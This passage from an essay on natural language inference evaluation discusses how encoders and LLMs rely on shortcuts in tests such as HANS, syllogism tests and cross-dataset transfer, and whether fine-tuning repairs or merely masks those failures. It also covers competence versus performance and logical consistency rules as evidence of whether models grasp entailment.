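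A model that followed this rule would never answer "neutral". Even if the rule worked on every entailment and contradiction, the model could not score above 67%, and the best model got 65%. The rule probably comes from the training data, where a negation in the hypothesis is a cue for contradiction. The format may also have made models less likely to answer "neutral", because MNLI's workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding new details, while the hypotheses of these syllogisms contain almost no words that aren't in the premise.

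The "contradiction" label is open to dispute, because "No Germans are fingerprint collectors" contradicts its premise only if there are Germans. If there were none, both sentences would be true, like the two about unicorns, so the strict label is neutral. Few people would object to "contradiction", since there are Germans, but a model could be marked wrong for answering "neutral". This doesn't explain the models' failure, because they failed on the neutral items, and the neutral example is neutral whether or not there are any Germans. The 12 valid forms don't depend on that assumption either.

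Gubelmann and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody talks like their test sentences. They replied that the inferences are still valid, and that students have learned logic from such examples for millennia. This reply is fair if the claim is that a model has learned entailment in general, but weaker if the claim is only that a model can draw everyday inferences, which has to be tested with everyday sentences.

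### One changed word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, kept their test pairs as close as possible to SNLI. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word also appears in the training set. Three people checked each of the 8,193 pairs. People find the new pairs easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1%, against 87.7% on SNLI.

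Three networks trained on SNLI scored between 85% and 88% on SNLI but only between 52% and 66% on the new pairs. A program that only looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 85.8% on the new pairs.

ESIM's results suggest that it had memorised particular pairs of words. It labelled 40% of sentence pairs correctly when the two contrasting words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data, 71% when they had done so one to four times, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times. It scored 96% on colours, which are common in photo captions, and 3% on planets, which are not. ESIM could reliably apply whatever it had learned about contradiction only to words it had already seen opposed. These errors don't show that it had learned nothing about contradiction, because knowing that Mars isn't Venus is more a matter of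 vocabulary than logic.

ESIM's 99.7% accuracy on synonyms may overstate what it learned about them. Glockner and colleagues think the models answered "entailment" there because the sentences were almost identical, which would be another case of the overlap shortcut. About 87% of the test pairs are contradictions, and a model using that shortcut would get most of them wrong.

These networks predate BERT, which learns a lot about words before it is trained on NLI data, so their scores are a poor guide to how later encoders would do.

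### From one dataset to another

A model trained on one NLI dataset can be tested on another, so checking whether its skill carries over doesn't require a specially designed test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) did this with six models in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. On average, accuracy was 24.9 points lower on another dataset's test set than on that of the dataset the model was trained on. The table shows the results for ESIM and BERT.

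| Model and training data | SNLI test (%) | MNLI test (%) | SICK test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, trained on SNLI | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| ESIM, trained on MNLI | 66.4 | 76.8 | 47.9 |
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

The average of 24.9 points mixes the effect of changing the training data with differences in difficulty between the tests. Comparing models on the same test is fairer. BERT scored ten points lower on SNLI when trained on MNLI instead of SNLI, and 8.5 points lower on MNLI when trained on SNLI instead of MNLI. ESIM lost about 22 and 18 points in the same comparisons. BERT's pre-training evidently helped, and most of its skill carried over between these two datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava got almost the same score in 2026, when BERT trained on MNLI reached 80.1% on SNLI. RoBERTa reached 84.3%.

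Always answering "neutral" on SICK would score about 57%, and BERT did no better after training on either dataset. Training on both raised its score to only 59.1%, even though SICK's sentences describe simple scenes, much as SNLI's do. Part of the loss is due to the labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noted that SICK defines contradiction more narrowly, closer to its meaning in logic, and Kalouli and colleagues found many SICK labels that were inconsistent or wrong. A person who had learned SNLI's conventions perfectly would lose points on SICK too. A low transfer score can therefore reflect a change in what the labels mean. This is less of a problem with HANS, because a sentence doesn't entail the version with "senators" and "artist" swapped under any labeling convention.

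### Prompted LLMs and remembered facts

Prompted LLMs should be less prone than encoders to MNLI's shortcuts, but researchers often fine-tune LLMs on MNLI before testing them on HANS. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a study in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, did about equally well on HANS, although GPT-3 is several hundred times larger. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) likewise uses HANS to test a Llama 2 model trained on MNLI. These experiments are better evidence about the effects of fine-tuning than about how LLMs draw inferences when they are only prompted.

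LLMs can acquire other shortcuts from their training text. McKenna and colleagues found that LLMs of 2022 and 2023 tended to answer "entailment" if they classified the hypothesis as true. They tested this on pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the other way round. An LLM that has memorised the second statement but not the first will get both directions right without comparing the sentences.

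To separate memory from inference, one test changed the names in the sentence pairs. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if the names are replaced with "location X" and "food Y", or with another place and food. Replacing the names changed the LLMs' answers, which should not happen if they relied on the meaning of "exports tons of". The LLMs also did worse with names that are common in news text than with rare ones, presumably because common names bring up more remembered facts.

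The results resemble those on HANS. The LLMs scored misleadingly well on items where relying on memory gives the correct label, and some were close to random where it gives the wrong one. The experiment has weaknesses. When McKenna and colleagues paired hypotheses with random premises, they counted every answer of "entailment" as an error, even though they found that 9.6% of these pairs were real entailments. They also had to put four solved examples in the prompt because the LLMs were sometimes near chance without any, which shows how much weaker these models were than current ones.

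*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this bias from the cues in NLI datasets because the bias comes from pre-training rather than from how workers wrote hypotheses. Earlier attempts to correct it replaced names with general types or showed the model examples that contradict known facts. The 2024 paper instead has the LLM write several factual variants of the original question and uses the answers as additional evidence.

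### Syllogisms for LLMs

Syllogisms are a good test of whether remembered facts influence a model's answers, because a conclusion can be true without following from the premises, or follow from them and be false. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) gave Pythia and Llama models two premises and nine options, including "Nothing follows". They told the models to reason step by step before answering. "Nothing follows" is the correct option for 37 of the 64 combinations of premises.

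Llama 3 did better than people on the combinations of premises that have a valid conclusion. But on those that have none, the best model chose "Nothing follows" only 32.5% of the time. A review of six studies puts people's accuracy at about 45% where a conclusion follows and 41% where none does. The smaller Llama 3 model's answers fit an old theory that people err by choosing a conclusion whose quantifier matches those in the premises. So an LLM in 2024 and the encoders of 2022 both tended not to answer that nothing follows, and both seem to have relied on words like "some" and "no".

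The best LLMs have since largely overcome this. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 LLMs whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed. These were 40 syllogisms in four versions each: the original, one with nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They also varied the prompt and the randomness of the models' output, and averaged the results.

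Six of the 14 models scored above 95% and five scored below 70%, where always answering "incorrect" would get 52.5%. Size does not explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, reached 99.5%, while a Llama model with 70 billion got 69.8%. The high scores go against an expectation from 2022, when Gubelmann and colleagues cited evidence from DeepMind that logical reasoning gained little from larger models. Other changes in training were evidently enough to reach these scores, though larger size alone may not have been.

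Poddar and colleagues also compared syllogisms where logic and common belief agree with syllogisms where they conflict. In one example of conflict, the premises are that everything with an engine needs oil and that cars need oil. The conclusion, that cars have engines, is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

| LLM | All syllogisms (%) | Logic and belief agree (%) | Logic and belief conflict (%) |
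|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 61.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 |

The researchers interpret the gap between the last two columns as belief bias, which they found in 12 of the 14 models. For the weaker models, much of the gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "incorrect". Because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, most of the syllogisms in the "agree" group are invalid (64 of 82) and most in the "conflict" group are valid (58 of 78). A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points with no belief bias.

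Llama 3.3 70B does tend to answer "incorrect", since it accepted only 47% of the valid syllogisms. That tendency alone would produce roughly 23 points of the observed 32-point gap. Gemma accepted 93% of the valid syllogisms but also many invalid ones, and its gap is in the opposite direction, as expected from a model that tends to answer "correct".

The top models' results don't have this problem, because these models were right nearly every time in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 accepted almost no invalid syllogisms. They did about as well with made-up things, such as blargs and zimons, as with real ones, so they can't have been relying on remembered facts about the subject matter. They may well have learned the valid forms from logic textbooks, as people do, but applying a known form to new words is a legitimate way to draw an inference. However,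 the study covers only a small part of logic, and it doesn't test contradiction, because the models only had to decide whether a conclusion followed.

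## What failing or passing such a test shows

An encoder that scores around 85% on MNLI can still get every pair with a swapped subject and object wrong. Gubelmann and colleagues think it would be a conceptual mistake to say that such a model had learned the task at all. Their argument, which one could call the argument from collapse, goes as follows:

- The task is to identify the logical relation between two statements, and it stays the same whether or not the statements come from the dataset.
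- Someone who has learned a task may do somewhat worse on very different material, but their performance does not collapse.
- The performance of these models does collapse outside the dataset.
- So the models have learned something other than the task.

The collapse is well documented for encoders, but the best LLMs do not collapse on syllogisms, so the argument doesn't apply to them on that task. The argument's other two steps are easier to dispute, and its conclusion is less damaging if a little extra training removes the failure.

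### Whether the task stays the same

Gubelmann and colleagues also believe that MNLI focuses on defeasible reasoning, while their syllogisms require strict entailment. If they are right about both, the task did change, which contradicts the first step of their argument. A person who had learned to accept probable inferences would also lose points on a strict test.

We can check how much of the failure this explains by looking at items on which both standards agree. For example, the premise of the neutral syllogism about German fingerprint collectors gives no good reason to believe the hypothesis, yet the encoders almost never labelled such pairs neutral.

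A change of labeling standard is also a good explanation for some of the points models lost on HANS, but not for their collapse in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues point out that "The actor was helped by the judge" suggests, without strictly implying, that the actor did not help the judge. For the hypothesis that the actor did help the judge, an MNLI annotator might therefore choose "contradiction" and a logician "neutral", but neither would choose "entailment", as the models did.

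### What the training data leave open

A model can also fail because its training data fit more than one rule. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Their definition covers problems that can be solved by working up from the parts to the whole. Each operation has to appear in the training data with every input it could receive, so that a simple learner that memorises the output for each input will get every test item right.

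Take the sentences "if p then q" and "if p then not q", where p and q can each be true or false. That makes eight cases. Suppose the training data contain the four in which p and q have opposite truth values, along with the truth value of each part:

| p | q | Sentence | What "if" receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | if p then q | true, false | false |
| true | false | if p then not q | true, true | true |
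| false | true | if p then q | false, true | true |
| false | true | if p then not q | false, false | true |

These four cases show the result of "if" for every combination of truth values and the result of "not" for both truth values. The learner can now work out "if p then not q" when p and q are both true, although it has never seen that case. "Not q" is false because q is true, and "if" gives "false" for a true sentence followed by a false one. Without the last row, the learner would have no example of "not" applied to a true sentence, so a wrong answer would not show that the learner is weak.

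Geiger and colleagues prove that some earlier tests were unfair in this sense, because their designers had kept whole patterns of reasoning out of the training data. Nobody appears to have checked HANS in the same way, but it would probably be unfair by this standard too. McCoy and colleagues made sure that MNLI contains the verbs in the constructions they used, which is a much weaker condition than MNLI having examples that show how each construction affects what a sentence entails.

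*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) concludes that models are not at fault for failing such tests when their training data offer easier ways to get high accuracy. That may be fair, but a collapse in accuracy is still evidence that the models haven't learned inference. It is much weaker evidence that networks of this type *cannot* learn it, since different training data might have taught them.

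Some networks fail even when the data are sufficient. Geiger and colleagues generated pairs such as "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock", which entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock" (assuming tall kids and large rocks exist). They trained six networks on 500,000 pairs that met their standard of fairness. The four standard designs scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, although one of them, an LSTM, got 98% of its training pairs right. The other two networks, which received both sentences as a single tree with matching words already aligned, scored 80% and 90%. The researchers blame the low scores on the standard designs, three of which compress each sentence separately before comparing the two.

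These were small networks without pre-training, so we can infer little from their scores about BERT, let alone LLMs. The standard of fairness also applies only to a learner that already builds up meanings along a tree. For a learner that doesn't, the same 500,000 pairs are compatible with many other rules.

### One hundred copies of BERT

If more than one rule fits MNLI, chance should affect which one a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

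On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526. But on the HANS pairs where the overlap shortcut fails, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

| Premise | Hypothesis, which does not follow | Worst run (%) | Average (%) | Best run (%) |
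|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
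| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Two runs with practically the same MNLI score got 0% and 66% on swapped sentences, which is some of the clearest evidence that an MNLI score cannot show which rule a model follows. The difference also means that a very low score on swaps in one run does not show that other runs would score as low. The single BERT model in the original HANS experiment got 0% on swaps, the bottom of the range.

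The results are still bad for BERT. Guessing gets 50% on HANS, so even the best run had hardly mastered the difference between subject and object. Results for the other two shortcuts varied less between runs, with accuracy never above 14% where the subsequence shortcut fails or 24% where the constituent shortcut fails. Word overlap also seems to cause errors on MNLI. In one pair that all 100 models got wrong, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

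McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that many different settings of a network's weights fit MNLI equally well, so small accidents in training decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that the runs that did well on overlap pairs and the runs that did badly lie in separate "basins", regions of good weight settings with worse settings in between. Children, by contrast, hear very different sentences and end up with much the same grammar. McCoy, Min and Linzen infer that networks might vary less if they had stronger built-in preferences or if their training data covered more constructions.

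### Repairing the failure

One way to find out why a model fails a difficult test is to train it further on a few of the test's items. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) do this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, then measure the model's accuracy on new items from both the difficult test and the original dataset.

| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model does well on both datasets | The original training data lacked variety |
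| Neither score changes | The model has a real weakness |
| The score on the original dataset falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because one has cues that the other lacks |

They tried this on "stress tests" made by altering MNLI pairs. One test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another "and false is not true". These additions don't affect whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis, but they lowered the accuracy of ESIM, an older network. After training on 100 examples from the relevant test, ESIM recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy on both tests and still did well on MNLI. Training on examples with spelling mistakes did not help much on the spelling test, even for a version of ESIM that processed individual letters.

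HANS gives a similar result to the "true is true" test. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, it did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. So nothing about BERT's design prevents it from doing well on both datasets.

The failures on syllogisms were harder to fix. Gubelmann and colleagues trained two encoders further on syllogisms, then tested the encoders on neutral syllogisms held out for the test. They did this twice, with about 110,000 syllogisms for training and validation the first time and 71,000 the second.

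| Encoder | MNLI before (%) | Neutral syllogisms / MNLI after 110,000 (%) | Neutral syllogisms / MNLI after 71,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 87 | 100 / 72 | 62 / 70 |
| DistilBERT | 81 | 100 / 38 | 61 / 53 |

The researchers conclude that these models need many examples and have difficulty combining what MNLI requires with what the syllogisms require, but neither conclusion is secure. They also ran a rule-based system with no training on the syllogisms, which scored 89% on the first set of test items and 23% on the second. The two sets must therefore contain rather different items, so the fall from 100% to about 62% may not be due to having fewer examples.

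The loss on MNLI may be ordinary forgetting, since the extra training used only syllogisms, whereas McCoy and colleagues mixed their new pairs with MNLI. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes another precaution, which is to try several training settings and keep the model with the best average across the old and new data.

The 100% score is also less impressive than it looks, because every test item was neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would get the same score, but it would get only about a third of MNLI right, which is close to DistilBERT's 38%.

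### Whether repair reveals an ability or installs a shortcut

Liu and colleagues found a clear case in which training a model to fix a failure taught it a shortcut. After training on only 100 examples from a test of numerical reasoning, ESIM recovered all the accuracy it had lost on that test, but its accuracy on MNLI dropped substantially. It seemed unlikely that a network could learn arithmetic so quickly, so they looked at the data and found that three simple rules correctly labeled over 80% of the items. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. A model that had learned this rule would answer "neutral" if told that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and asked whether he has less than 750, although the correct answer is entailment.

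Part of the HANS repair was of this kind too. McCoy and colleagues repeated the retraining without some of the sentence types, then tested BERT on the ones they had left out. It did well on sentences that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But it got 0% on passives where the hypothesis follows, probably because in all the passives in its new training data the hypothesis didn't follow. BERT seems to have replaced one bad rule, that the same words mean entailment, with another, that a passive means no entailment.

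Retraining on one construction and testing on others is therefore the better experiment. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used it in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* to compare two explanations of BERT's failure. The first is that BERT already represents the grammar but has not learned from MNLI that grammar matters to inference, in which case a few examples of one construction should also improve its accuracy on others. The second is that BERT did not learn the necessary grammar in pre-training, in which case it would have to learn each construction separately.

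"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" describes an experiment that added new pairs to BERT's training data by swapping subject and object in sentences from MNLI. In one such pair, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI's training set, raised accuracy on HANS's swapped pairs to 100%. With 1,215 pairs, average accuracy on all the pairs where the overlap shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

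Much of the gain was on constructions that the new pairs did not target. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") and from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager"). Adding examples with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the examples had to be grammatical. But accuracy on passives reached only 13%, and adding passives to the training data raised it even less.

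Part of the change must be that BERT learned to answer "entailment" less often when the words overlap, because accuracy fell on the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. But that can't explain the whole result, since the best model did about equally well on both kinds of pair, and an indiscriminate shift could only bring both to about 50%. Most plausibly, BERT had learned most of the relevant grammar, except passives, before it saw MNLI, and a few hundred examples taught it to use that grammar for inference.

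Other repairs have been less successful. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that extra training on altered examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered items about tables but lowered it on the original ones. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) recommends controlling how the repair examples differ from the test items, because success on near copies shows little about whether a model has learned the type of inference being tested.

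### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (what a system knows or can do under ideal conditions) from performance (how it behaves on a particular occasion). A fluent speaker can slip and say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses infants and chimpanzees to explain how the distinction applies to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in the air, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, which could be due to their vocal tracts. To rule this out, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who never mastered its grammar. His failure was more informative because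 his vocal tract could not explain it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. They readily explain away a model's successes as tricks, but rarely ask whether something irrelevant caused its failures. The paper describes three such causes:

- **The way of asking.** Language models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask the model which sentence is better English.
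- **Too little computation.** A model may fail if it has to answer at once and succeed if it can write out its reasoning first.
- **Interference.** A small network that had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic still made mistakes, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way.

BERT's failure on HANS seems to show that it had the grammatical competence but lacked part of the inferential competence. The failure looks most like interference, with the overlap shortcut overriding what BERT had learned about grammar. But Millière and Rathkopf count a cause of failure as irrelevant to an ability only if it is conceptually independent of that ability, and knowing that what follows from a sentence depends on who did what to whom is hardly independent of knowing about entailment.

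Repair by further training also differs from the puppet show because it changes the model. The puppet show changed how psychologists measured what infants knew, without teaching the infants anything about gravity. Firestone discusses image networks that classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, and that began to rely on shape only after training on pictures in which texture was useless. He takes this to show that the networks could have used shape all along, but it certainly shows only the weaker claim that they could learn to.

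Prompted LLMs are more like the infants, because researchers can change the question without changing the model. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows" when they had to reason step by step, even when it was correct. They did give that answer when the researchers put the question another way, so the score near 0% was partly a result of the method.

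This defence could excuse any failure, because one can always imagine some obstacle that hid a model's ability. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacles and seeing whether the model still fails. In his example, nine image networks could learn whether two shapes touched but stayed near chance on whether they were the same, even after training on that question. The closest parallel in NLI is that Geiger and colleagues' standard networks failed even with sufficient training data.

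### Systematic errors in people

People who have learned to draw inferences can still fail almost completely on a new kind of example, contrary to what the argument from collapse assumes. Eisape and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with 139 people who had answered all 64 types of syllogism by choosing among eight conclusions and "nothing follows". Given the premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people concluded that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% gave the correct answer, that some chemists are not artists, while random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

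Hardly anyone would conclude from this mistake that people have no idea what follows from what. People can usually see the mistake once someone describes an artist who is a chemist but not a baker. So the second step of the argument is too strong, unless accuracy collapses on much more than one type of example.

On the 27 combinations that have a valid conclusion, people answered correctly about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. The models did well on some syllogisms that people find hard, but the three errors that people make most consistently were also unusually consistent in the models. The order of the terms in the premises influenced both people and models, though it makes no logical difference. Both also tended to avoid answering "nothing follows", the models more strongly than people. These models are from 2023, and some later LLMs make almost no mistakes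 on syllogisms.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against overlooking errors in people while demanding near-perfect accuracy from models. That is a good reason not to exaggerate the encoders' trouble with neutral syllogisms, although they got fewer than 10% right, which is far worse than people do. People and models also have to be tested under comparable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people seemed to understand nested clauses better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the LLMs did at least as well as people.

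The parallel is weaker for HANS. People do misread some sentences like those in HANS. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin, although it was in the attic. But the Mechanical Turk workers' errors on HANS were spread evenly over entailment and non-entailment items, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were non-entailments labelled as entailments. Tiredness and limited memory explain many human errors, but they can't explain why BERT would label "The senators mentioned the artist" as entailing "The artist mentioned the senators".

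### What a pass rules out

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity, just as failing one doesn't disprove it. A pass on HANS is strong evidence that a model doesn't use the three shortcuts HANS targets, because a model that used them would fail, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses no others. For example, HANS would not expose a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis mentions a cat. The retrained BERT does well on most of HANS but uses a new rule about passives that has little to do with inference. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) mentions a similar worry that repaired models have learned the quirks of the challenge set.

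Using an existing dataset from another source doesn't necessarily help, because it may contain the same cues. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this for question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked models trained on a dataset called SQuAD by their accuracy on five other datasets, and separately by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on items that the shortcut solves with its accuracy on items that it doesn't.

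If accuracy on unfamiliar data reveals shortcuts, ranking models by that accuracy should give a similar order to ranking them by how little they rely on shortcuts. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and around 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.75 for the dataset NewsQA but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for SQuAD's own test items, even though they are not out-of-distribution. The top model on NewsQA relied on shortcuts more than the top model on SQuAD did, so even a high correlation did not guarantee finding the best model.

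This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA lost 15% to 16% of their accuracy on SQuAD items that the shortcuts don't solve, about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore score well on a new dataset by using a shortcut it learned from another, which can be mistaken for generalisation.

The study examines a different task and covers only known shortcuts. But NLI is vulnerable to the same problem, and BERT's 80% accuracy on SNLI after training on MNLI could come partly from cues the two datasets share.

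A model's training data may also have included the test. This is not a concern for the original BERT, which dates from 2018, before HANS. But McCoy and colleagues put HANS and the code that generates it on GitHub, and Gubelmann and colleagues did the same with their syllogisms. The training data of an LLM trained on later web text could include both, with labels. New items would help, but they need new sentence patterns as well as new words. Replacing HANS's judges and senators with plumbers and pilots would rule out memorised pairs, but the LLM could still have memorised the 30 templates.

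## Consistency and internal mechanism as evidence of a concept

A model could pass every test on unfamiliar pairs and still leave premise 4 of the argument open. That premise leads from correct sorting to a learned concept, and the size of the step depends on what "learning entailment" means. The phrase could refer to:

- judging pairs, which means giving the right label to a wide range of particular sentence pairs;
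- following the rules, which means giving answers that fit together as the relation requires (if A entails B and B entails C, the system also answers that A entails C);
- reasoning about entailment, which means treating the relation itself as a subject, as a student does when explaining why an argument is invalid.

A high score on SNLI is direct evidence only that a model can judge sentence pairs, not that it can state the rules of entailment or follow them consistently. People can have one of these abilities without the others. Most people judge pairs well without ever having thought about the rules, and a student can recite the definition of transitivity and then violate it in an essay.

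### What it takes to have a concept

Some philosophers hold that concepts are abilities. On this view, the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Concepts*, 2005). The view doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. In Daniel Dennett's example, it can make sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even if its program contains no representation of that idea.

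Critics of benchmarks tend to give this view too little credit. We attribute concepts to children because of what they say and do, without examining their neurons. If a system's answers respected entailment across every kind of sentence it could process, it would be odd to deny that it had the concept because nobody had found a symbol for entailment inside it. But its answers would have to do so for all those sentences, not just the ten thousand in a test set. Drawing inferences is also part of this view, so sorting sentence pairs may not be quite enough even by its standard.

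Inferential-role theories hold that having a concept means being disposed to reason with it in certain ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from research on children. The key to grasping division properly is understanding that repeated division makes a quantity smaller but never reduces it to zero. A child who completes a division worksheet perfectly but expects repeated halving to reach zero lacks part of the concept. By the same reasoning, a model whose answers violate transitivity lacks part of the concept of entailment, however many pairs it labels correctly.

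The encyclopedia also distinguishes having access to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from being disposed to make an inference, such as that something is a mammal because it is a whale. An LLM can easily produce the sentence "entailment is transitive", but only its answers about particular sentences show whether it is also disposed to infer accordingly.

Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a further requirement. Anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of other things and properties. Philosophers dispute how strong the constraint should be, and *The generality of particular thought* defends only a weak version. For NLI, the constraint suggests that a system with the concept of entailment or contradiction should be able to apply that concept to new combinations of words it already handles.

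High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has learned entailment and contradiction. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, trained networks on generated sentences such as "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock". Three of the networks averaged about 96% on new pairs, but only between 27% and 36% on pairs that were neutral solely because their nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs differed. These networks had learned how "every", "some" and "not" interact, but they tended to treat different words, such as "wild" and "Swiss" or "sells" and "rubs", as if they meant the same thing.

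### Consistency without correct labels

A consistency test needs no gold labels, which is a great advantage because annotators often disagree. If a model predicts that A contradicts B but that B doesn't contradict A, it has violated the symmetry of strict contradiction. Some violations are justifiable, however. A can make B probable and B can make C probable without A making C probable, and Blanck and colleagues found that swapping two sentences can change whom "the man" refers to.

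Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, wrote down five rules:

1. Every sentence entails itself.
2. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A.
3. If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
4. If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
5. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

Of three networks tested on sentences from SNLI's training set, ESIM had the highest SNLI accuracy, at 87%, but broke the second rule for 9.8% of the contradictions it predicted. The least accurate network scored 81% on SNLI but broke the second rule 46.2% of the time and failed to recognise that a sentence entails itself 23.8% of the time. Hardly any SNLI items test whether a sentence entails itself, so a model can score well without having learned that it does.

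BERT was not much more consistent. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model that scored about 90% on SNLI. When the model answered that one sentence entails a second and that the second contradicts a third, it failed to answer that the first contradicts the third about 46% of the time. When it predicted a contradiction between two captions, it did not predict one in the opposite order about 60% of the time. The captions were sampled at random, so whether two of them contradict each other often depends on whether the reader assumes they describe the same scene, but that assumption should not change with their order.

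Both groups of researchers then trained their models to follow the rules. Violations fell sharply, but accuracy barely changed, with ESIM going from 87.3% to 87.6% on SNLI. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model trained with the rules and 1% of the labels was much more consistent than one trained without them on all the labels. Networks can learn to give consistent answers, but they evidently don't learn this from labelled pairs alone.

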